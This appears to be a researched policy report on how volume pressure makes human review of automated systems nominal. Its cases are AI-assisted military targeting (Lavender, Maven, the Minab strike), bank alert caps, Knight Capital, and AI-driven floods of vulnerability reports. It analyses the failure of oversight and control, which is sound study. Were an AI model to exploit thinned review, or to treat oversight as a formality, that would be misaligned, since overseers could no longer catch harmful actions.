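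According to Fortune, the officers gave two reasons for such short checks: the list was very long, and most of the people on it were of low importance. The length of the list is a clear case of throughput pressure. No published source gives the number of officers who did the checking, so the time available for each target cannot be calculated. Checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. A hypothetical team of fifty officers could do the longer version in about 46 eight-hour days. Proper review of the whole list would have been slow and labor-intensive, but an army willing to strike more slowly could have done it.

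The Israeli military disputes this account of human involvement. According to a commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says the computer's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. The military has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and says its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that the system exists. Fortune said it could not verify the unnamed sources.

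Both accounts could be true. The rules may require an independent examination, and the officer may spend only 20 seconds on it, which would make the oversight nominal. Records of how long each approval took and how often officers rejected a name could settle the question, but the military has not published any.

### Maven and the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to the armed forces, starting with searching drone footage. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. In testimony to Congress, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley (2026), called the original task ideal for AI because it was repetitive, the volume of data was huge and human fatigue was a serious problem.

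The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison concerns efficiency and sets an exercise against a real war, so it is little evidence of how well 20 people would catch mistakes in combat. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, gave a more modest figure. He said that Maven allowed staff to plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, which cites The Economist.

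Army leaders hope to go further. Probasco describes their aim as "one thousand high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting targets that soldiers dismiss as well as those they choose. At that rate, the cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time per decision, which would have to cover all the work that people in the cell still do. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the aim as helping a commander to process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which would leave 3.6 seconds for each if a single commander considered them separately.

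Many of those decisions could be easy, such as dismissing an obvious farm truck. The army has also not said that 20 people would be enough to make 1,000 of them. But a goal measured in decisions per hour favours the team that examines each case least, unless someone also measures how many decisions were right.

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and CSIS estimates that the number has since reached about 80,000. Far less detail is available on its use in particular operations in 2025 than on its use in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war with Maven's help. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that they also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Maven to generate and prioritise targets.

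CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003. These comparisons almost certainly measure different things, because if the recent pace was 1,000 targets a day, US forces could have hit somewhat under 500 a day in 2003 without Maven. The larger gain may be that the work now takes so few people.

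The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That fits CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026), which show the campaign settling at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the total at 13,500 strikes and reports that Maven supported almost all of them. Kane and Chaudhry cite Project Maven's claim that it has since accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day.

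A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war, and many teams can work at once. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the targets.

Officials say that people remained in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes his statement in a 2026 report. Some of the time that AI saves used to be spent collecting data, but some may have been spent checking it, and Cooper did not distinguish between the two.

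Outsiders can't easily do so either. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven was performing. Even the leaders of the House defence committee did not know how the military was using AI against Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The officials' and witnesses' statements are informed opinions, not measurements of review.

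### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US forces struck a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iran said the attack killed 168 children. A United Nations mission later reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The school's building had once been part of a military complex, and outdated data reportedly still labelled it a military facility, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

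EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site struck in Minab. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and AI's role remains unresolved.

A reviewer with a recent satellite image and a few minutes to study it might have noticed that the building had become a school. But armed forces made this kind of mistake long before AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because US databases still had its old address. To show that throughput pressure contributed to the strike on Minab, investigators would have to establish how many targets the reviewers handled that day and what they looked at for this one.

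### How far the two cases fit the six steps

The sharp rise in target volume, the first of the six steps to lost oversight, is well documented for both Israel and the United States. The evidence that review capacity failed to keep up is less direct. Israeli officers said their list was too long to check carefully, and the US Army presents a far smaller staff as one of Maven's main benefits. But neither country has released staffing figures for its wartime reviewers.

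Only the Gaza case offers direct evidence that people examined each target less closely. That evidence is testimony, which the military disputes, but it is specific and describes a change over time. The case also supports the fourth step, in which bad actions pass unseen, because the army knew of a substantial error rate and its officers used a check that could not find most of the errors. Minab was certainly an error, but nobody has shown publicly that reviewers missed it because they were rushed.

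Judgements about whether armed forces could restore closer review rest mostly on inference. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. If commands cut targeting staff because of the new software, they could not quickly replace the experienced people they lost. Still, a commander could immediately order longer checks and accept fewer strikes. Both wars have caused great harm to civilians, but the public evidence cannot show how much of it closer review would have prevented.

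### Feasible precautions in attack

International humanitarian law requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. These duties appear in Article 57 of a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the treaty, but both accept that they must take feasible precautions.

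The treaty duty to verify targets requires what is "feasible", which governments usually take to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. It therefore sets no minimum review time. Soldiers under fire may have only seconds to verify a target. An attacking side has a harder time claiming that it lacked time to verify a list its staff drew up in advance, because it chooses how many of those targets to strike each day. If its reviewers can properly verify 300 a day and it strikes 1,000, it has created the shortage of time itself. The treaty text does not specify whether a self-imposed pace counts as a circumstance that limits what is feasible.

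### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The 2023 update kept a requirement that people who authorise or operate such weapons do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the phrase about human judgement has lacked a clear definition. The phrase sets no minimum time per target and no maximum workload for a reviewer.

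The directive also doesn't cover systems such as Maven, because it governs weapons and these systems recommend what to attack. When software nominates a building, an officer approves it in a few seconds and a crew fires an ordinary missile, no autonomous weapon is involved. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's existing terms because nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

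In 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive. The deadline passed in early September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, apparently without a published revision. A defence official told NOTUS that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." Assigning responsibility this way does not ensure that those people have enough time to prevent a bad strike.

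The Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed requirements in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill. People would have to be able to supervise the systems and to intervene or shut them down. The military would keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets, and a central record of failures and near misses. These records would help investigators after a case like Minab. However, NOTUS points out that the draft does not explain what human judgement would look like in practice. The provisions also do not tie the number of targets to the number of reviewers, and the Pentagon office that would check whether the systems work as intended faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* adds that, after grave harm to civilians, no rule requires the military to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly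 for what happened.

### Accuracy per target and total harm

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it makes each decision better as well as faster. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can search large datasets faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst working alone. The retired general Joseph Votel gave Task & Purpose a similar reason for using AI in target selection. Software doesn't tire when it analyzes video all night, and it can combine evidence that used to be held in separate systems, including evidence that civilians are nearby.

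Delay can also lead to deaths. If a mobile launcher is about to fire at a city, an hour of extra checking may let it fire and drive away. There is less reason to rush a decision about a warehouse that will still be there next week. Reviewers could therefore give the longest checks to targets that will stay in place.

Little is known about how accurate these systems are in combat. In 2024, Maven's algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then. Those figures also describe only the first step, after which an analyst can still reject the label. But the Brennan Center warns that newer AI models also produce false but persuasive analysis, which makes automation bias more likely in the heat of war. Analysts need time to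 question a recommendation, and the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that they must know when to do so.

Even if AI does make each strike more accurate, it can still lead to more mistaken strikes. Naito's point that rising volume can outweigh a falling error rate matters especially here, because a single error can kill a family. A force that hits 100 targets a day and is wrong about 10% of them makes 10 mistaken strikes. If AI lets it hit 1,000 a day and cuts the error rate to 4%, it makes 40. The error rate would have to fall to 1% to keep the number at 10.

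Supporters can answer that more strikes may end a war sooner. In the example, the faster campaign would have to finish in a quarter of the time to avoid making more mistaken strikes in total than the slower one. That is possible in principle, but it has not happened in the war with Iran. O'Connor reported in late November 2026, almost nine months after the war began, that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

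Targets added as a list grows are also likely to have less military value, because commanders usually strike the most valuable ones first. The danger to civilians from each strike does not necessarily fall as well. Lavender's list reportedly consisted mostly of people of low importance. Its 90% accuracy figure measured only whether it had identified the right people, so a strike on a correctly identified fighter at home counted as a success regardless of how many relatives were also killed.

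Better detection can lead to strikes that would not otherwise have happened. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died and the third lost an arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

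Shabibi also examined US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased but found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes it assisted remains classified.

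## Finance: automated trading and money-laundering alerts

In share trading, software sends orders too fast for anyone to approve each one, so firms and exchanges rely on automatic limits that block orders or halt trading. In money-laundering control, software flags unusual payments, but people still investigate them. Regulators and prosecutors have documented failures of both kinds of oversight in detail, partly from the companies' own records. This evidence is much stronger than the public evidence on military targeting, although the failures involved older software, not AI agents.

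### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a large American broker whose trades made up about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software traded by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to a software update that missed one server.

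Knight's router divided each customer order into smaller orders and sent these to the exchanges. The servers still held an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched it on after that, it would send orders without stopping.

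In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody noticed, because Knight did not require a second technician to check such updates.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders repeatedly. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of almost 1,500 a second. A person checking one trade every second, day and night, would have needed 46 days to check them all.

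Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but the monitoring screen sent no alerts, did not display the account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Staff also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they left it trading while they searched for the fault. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those too. By the end Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

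Knight is only partly a case of throughput pressure, because nobody there shortened a review when too many orders arrived. The firm relied on software to handle individual orders but had not built adequate automatic checks around it. Human review could still have helped before trading began. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the update could have prevented the incident. That check would have been feasible for a person because it covered eight servers rather than 4 million trades.

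### Automatic limits and what they miss

Knight was already subject to the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, as well as orders that are probably errors because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate other orders. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. People therefore remain responsible for setting and testing the limits, while software applies them to each order. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million.

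Exchanges add circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. In the United States, trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Other limits pause trading in a single stock. A kill switch cancels one firm's or system's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. A person or a pre-set limit can trigger it. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but the router had none.

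Circuit breakers and kill switches pause automated trading until people have caught up. This is workable in markets because a 15-minute pause usually costs much less than letting a serious error continue.

These controls compare a few numbers with fixed thresholds, so they miss any harmful trade whose numbers look normal. Knight had a price check, which limited how far an order's price could be from the best one on the market. It did not apply to the 212 customer orders, which had arrived before the market opened, and it could not detect an unwanted order at an ordinary price. A market-wide circuit breaker would probably not have helped either. Knight bought and sold shares in nearly equal amounts, so the effects on an index would largely have cancelled out, even though 37 stocks moved by more than 10%. A better check, which Knight lacked, would have compared the orders leaving the router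 with those entering it.

Someone also has to look for gaps in the limits, and that oversight can be nominal too, even when reviewers have months to do it. Before the failure, Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the market access rule, but their assessment mostly listed existing controls and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight system had traded on test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could fail in a similar way. The chief executive then signed a certificate without noticing that it did not state that the controls complied with the rule.

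### U.S. Bank's capped alerts

American banks must monitor payments for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Monitoring software raises an alert when a payment matches a rule or is unusual for the customer. An investigator then closes the alert or files a report. The payment has usually gone through by then, but a report can help the police, and the bank can close the account.

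A bank is supposed to set its money-laundering alert thresholds according to risk, then employ enough people to investigate the alerts. U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the country, instead set the number of alerts to match its staffing. Its parent company accepted this account in the *Statement of Facts* that formed part of its 2018 agreement with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

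One of the bank's tools scored every transaction by how unusual it was. On the software vendor's recommendation, the bank set the tool to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of one for every transaction above a certain score. Although the bank was growing, it cut this number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It said investigators should concentrate on a second tool, a set of 22 rules that were more likely to find suspicious activity. But it also capped the alerts from the six of those rules that produced the most. In June 2013 one report flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, because of their wire transfers. The bank investigated fewer than 100 of them.

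For much of this time the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. In December 2009 the officer in charge of money-laundering control warned a superior in a memo that suspicious activity reports would be 47% higher that year than in 2007 and police inquiries 123% higher, while staff had grown by 15.6%. The officer described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin". After getting no answer, the officer sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators. That July, other employees proposed a system to track subpoenas and similar legal demands, and expected it to produce 340 alerts a month. The officer replied that this was not practical until there were people to work on the alerts.

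The bank's own tests also showed that it was missing suspicious activity. In these below-threshold tests, investigators examined a sample of the alerts that fell just short of the threshold, which the bank would normally have ignored. If the threshold had been in the right place, few of these alerts would have deserved a report. In the year to November 2011, between 30% and 80% of them did, depending on which of the four rules was tested. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives the average as 50%. Staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank did not have enough investigators for the extra alerts.

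In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. According to the official minutes, it did so because most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway, although fewer than half did in the bank's own small sample. Prosecutors said the main reason was that the tests kept revealing a problem the bank was not fixing. Later that year a new officer ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts from the scoring tool. The bank replaced it with a minimum score chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, as before.

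After a regulator's order in 2015, the bank reviewed six months of past transactions. The review produced another 24,179 alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million of transactions. Only about 9% of the extra alerts led to a report, far below the rate in the tests, probably because the tests had sampled only alerts just below the cut-off. Split among 30 investigators, the extra alerts would have added about 800 to each person's workload over six months, or roughly six every working day.

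U.S. Bancorp, the parent company, agreed to pay $528 million, according to the prosecutors' announcement, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. This included $75 million for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, from which managers had hidden the caps. FinCEN received a further $70 million. The total across all agencies was $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018). By then the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements and had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

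### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain proper controls. According to the Justice Department's announcement (IRS, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, 2024), the bank's executives had enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget was not to rise from year to year even though the bank's profits and risks were growing.

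U.S. Bank had capped its alerts, but TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, out of automatic monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. The gap included domestic electronic transfers and most cheques. The bank added no new monitoring rules from at least 2014 until late 2022. Most of the unmonitored payments were probably ordinary wages and bills, but three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023.

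FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes how the staff shortage affected daily decisions at TD Bank, which has neither admitted nor denied the parts of this account that go beyond its guilty plea. The bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018. When a senior executive expressed concern in 2019, the global head of money-laundering control responded partly by suggesting that the bank look for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

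Managers also judged proposed monitoring rules by the work they would create. At one meeting about high-risk countries, they approved only changes that would not increase the number of alerts, so staff could remove countries that were no longer high-risk but could not add new ones. Adding every high-risk country to the rules for cash-machine withdrawals would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250%. In 2023, tests of a replacement system showed how much the old one was missing. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff, but it took no action until a regulator learned of the gaps.

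Clearing the backlog of alerts created a backlog of account closures. Requests to close customers' accounts rose by 62.5% in early 2019 as investigators worked through old cases, and until about that summer only one person on the team reviewed the requests for retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting for closure received more than $5 billion. Extra investigators can find more suspicious customers, but money keeps moving through those customers' accounts until someone else has time to act on the findings.

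The combined penalties were about $3.1 billion, of which FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The OCC (2024) also restricted the bank's growth, which limits how much activity its staff have to monitor.

### How a cap conceals the shortage

A trading limit stops the order itself, whereas a cap on alerts lets the payment go through and removes only the prompt to investigate it. Suppose 1,500 transactions a month deserve investigation and a bank's staff can handle 500. Utilisation is 300%, and the backlog visibly grows by 1,000 cases a month. If the bank sets its software to raise only 500 alerts, measured utilisation falls to 100%, the backlog stops growing, and staff fully investigate every alert. The department appears well run, but the other 1,000 transactions still take place and do not appear in its measured workload. TD Bank's board could at least see from the 70,000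 overdue alerts that the bank had too few staff.

A temporary cap could still be reasonable triage if it kept the 500 riskiest cases and the bank tested what it excluded, told its regulator and reduced its riskiest business until it had hired more people. U.S. Bank eventually reduced one such business. In July 2014 it stopped letting people without accounts send money through Western Union from its branches, a service its software had not monitored.

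The two banks provide good evidence for the first four of the six steps by which oversight can be lost. Their records show that work grew faster than the staff who did it, that managers responded by reducing scrutiny, and that suspicious payments then passed without investigation. The cases are weaker evidence for the fifth step, that the change becomes hard to reverse, because both banks rebuilt their review, and TD nearly doubled its money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024. But staff had been reporting the problem for years, and neither bank made most of these changes until regulators intervened. The sixth step, large harm, is clear at TD, where prosecutors connected the laundered money to international drug trafficking.

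Knight missed an error that led to a disastrous loss in less than an hour. Much of that loss fell on Knight, which gave it a strong reason to stop trading and repair its controls. Most of the harm from money laundering, however, falls on people outside the bank, so without penalties a bank saves money by employing too few investigators.

### AI agents that trade or investigate alerts

Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes the AI agents that American brokerage firms were beginning to explore in early 2026. Some carry out trades, and others monitor alerts for market manipulation or money laundering, with varying levels of human oversight. Ruppert is an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which the industry regulates itself.

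FINRA's advice has become more specific as use has grown. Its report for 2026 recommended human review of AI output and records of prompts and responses (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). By December 2026, a quarter of its member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026). FINRA now suggests keeping agents out of systems that trade, make payments or change accounts, and specifying who has the authority to shut them down. Knight's staff lacked clear guidance of that kind. But the suggestions are not binding, and following the first would rule out the trading agents that Ruppert describes.

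Retail brokers already let AI agents trade. Robinhood began letting customers connect an agent to a dedicated share-trading account on 27 May 2026, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), and several competitors launched similar products within about four months. Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents, and that customers bear all the risk of the trades. It notifies customers of every trade and lets them disconnect the agent at any time. The separate account can limit losses if the customer keeps little money in it. The notifications protect less because they arrive after the trade, and a customer who receives dozens a day may ignore them, as Knight's staff ignored their emails.

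In June 2026, Democratic members of a House committee asked the SEC how it intended to oversee these products. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes their concern about "the accountability of AI developers". They also warned that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and make a market shock worse. Each firm's internal limits cannot prevent this, because firms can all sell at once while staying within their own limits. A circuit breaker can pause trading, but only after prices have dropped.

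AI agents could be more useful for investigating alerts, since the banks' main problem was a shortage of investigators. If an agent had examined the 24,179 alerts that U.S. Bank suppressed and wrongly closed one in ten of those that deserved a report, it would have missed about 212 reports. The bank missed all 2,121 because it never examined those alerts. The comparison would be much less favourable if the bank had used the agent to replace careful investigators rather than supplement them.

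Neither Ruppert's account nor FINRA's published advice gives figures on how often such agents close alerts that should have been reported. A bank could measure this by asking experienced investigators to re-examine a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the agent's verdict. But U.S. Bank cancelled its own tests when the results showed it needed more staff, so regulators would have good reason to require such tests and receive the results directly.

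## Security operations: alerts and software flaws

People who defend computer networks can't slow attackers down, whereas an army can strike fewer targets and a bank can take on fewer customers. The defenders' work forms two queues. Analysts in a security operations centre judge alerts about possible attacks in progress, and software developers deal with reports of flaws that attackers could use later. AI made the queue of flaw reports grow very quickly in 2026, and public records show where the work piled up. The evidence on alerts is older and weaker.

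### How analysts sort alerts

Security software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as a login from an unusual country or a program that starts encrypting files. Many security operations centres divide their analysts into three tiers. Tier 1 looks at each alert first and closes or escalates it, often within minutes. Tier 2 investigates the escalated cases and works out how far an intruder got. Tier 3 handles the most serious intrusions and searches for attacks that raised no alert. Tier 1 usually has the least experienced analysts and the most cases, and if they wrongly close an alert, the more experienced analysts never see it.

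Analysts spend much of this effort on harmless events. Practitioners questioned for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) attributed most alarms to legitimate behaviour in their own organisations. An administrator who copies thousands of files to a new server can look just like a thief. To tell the difference, an analyst may have to ask the administrator, which takes time.

Figures on alerts that nobody examines come mostly from companies that sell security software. One of them, Vectra AI, surveyed 2,000 analysts in 2023. The analysts reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day and said they could not deal with 67% of them, or about 3,000. These are the analysts' own estimates, and some of the alerts they skipped were probably of kinds they knew to be harmless.

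*Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an official review, gives firmer evidence of the harm that can follow a missed alert. It examines a ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service, in which criminals encrypted its files and demanded payment. Antivirus software detected two common attack tools on the first infected computer on 31 March 2021, more than six weeks before the encryption. The software was set only to monitor, so it did not block them, and nobody investigated. On 13 May the service's security supplier warned of unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and staff responded by restarting servers. The encryption began the next day. The review describes a health service that had too little capacity to monitor its network, rather than one overwhelmed by a sudden rise in alerts.

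Machine triage could help such an organisation if it makes errors less often than an overloaded team does. Gelman, Taoufiq and colleagues (2023), in *That Escalated Quickly*, tested a machine-learning system on real alerts. It hid 54% of the false alarms and kept 95.1% of the alerts that needed action. If 20 of 1,000 alerts came from real attacks, the system would cut the queue to about 470 and hide one of the 20. A team that had time to check only 470 alerts, chosen at random, would miss about 11 of them. The system only ranks alerts, whereas a modern AI agent can also investigate them, so these error rates are a poor guide to how often agents would err.

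### Why defenders let machines block first

Many organisations let software isolate a computer from the network or lock an account before anyone approves it. Attackers often work at night, and an intruder with a stolen password can reach other machines while an alert waits for an analyst. Isolation is also usually easy to undo. An analyst can check the case afterwards and reconnect the machine, so human review is still useful.

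Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the harm a mistake would do. If wrongly isolating a computer costs $500 in lost work and a successful attack costs $1 million, isolating it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 2,000, provided that isolation prevents the loss. For a computer that controls a factory or supports an intensive care ward, wrongly isolating it could do as much harm as an attack. Organisations therefore often exempt such machines or require approval before isolating them.

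Automatic blocks can also go wrong on many machines at once. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook an essential Windows file for a virus, and computers around the world crashed or kept restarting. Hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery. Attackers can provoke blocks too, for example by entering wrong passwords until the system locks out the real user. If the analysts who reverse wrong blocks have a long queue, the people affected may wait hours to get back to work.

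### The 2026 surge in software flaws

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to steal data, take over a computer or stop it working. Someone discovers the flaw and reports it to the maintainers, the people responsible for the software. They check whether the flaw is real, then write and release a patch. Users are protected only once they install it.

Most publicly known flaws receive a number under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. The security company Cynet puts the total for 2025 at 48,185. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 for 2026 by 9 November, an average of about 300 a day. Clubic, a French technology site, reported later that month that the year's total had passed 100,000 and that VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI.

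APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that in the middle of 2026 FIRST, an association of incident response teams, revised its forecast for the year to roughly 66,000 new software flaws. By then, new flaws were running more than 46% above its original forecast. By early November, the count had exceeded the revised full-year forecast by more than 40%.

Large companies have been able to release many more patches. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic reported that one release by the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, which the news site Krebs on Security described as more than in any earlier full year. These companies can assign more paid staff to the work. But much of the software that other programs depend on is open source, and often only a few people maintain it, some of them unpaid.

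Checking findings costs far more than generating them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours, close to a year of one engineer's time, and cost about $128,000. Contrast sells security tools and may benefit from a high estimate, but even if each review took half as long, the reviews would cost about 200 times as much as the scan.

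### Project Glasswing's backlog

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to find flaws in important software. Partner companies scan their own products and do not publish most of the results. Anthropic also scans open-source software and publishes a running count of those findings (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
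| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The first large drop comes before any maintainer is involved. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". The firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report many of the confirmed flaws still waiting. It sent maintainers another 3,225 reports directly, without the firms' check.

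The second large drop comes between reporting and patching. By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97, according to Anthropic figures preserved by Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists. Over roughly the next five months, they received another 3,491 reports and patched another 532. The number of reported but unpatched findings tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Many of the reports were recent, so maintainers may still patch a good share of them.

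The press has reported a much lower count of fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed and lists 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 217 are part of the 629. The larger figure includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, even if they never replied to Anthropic.

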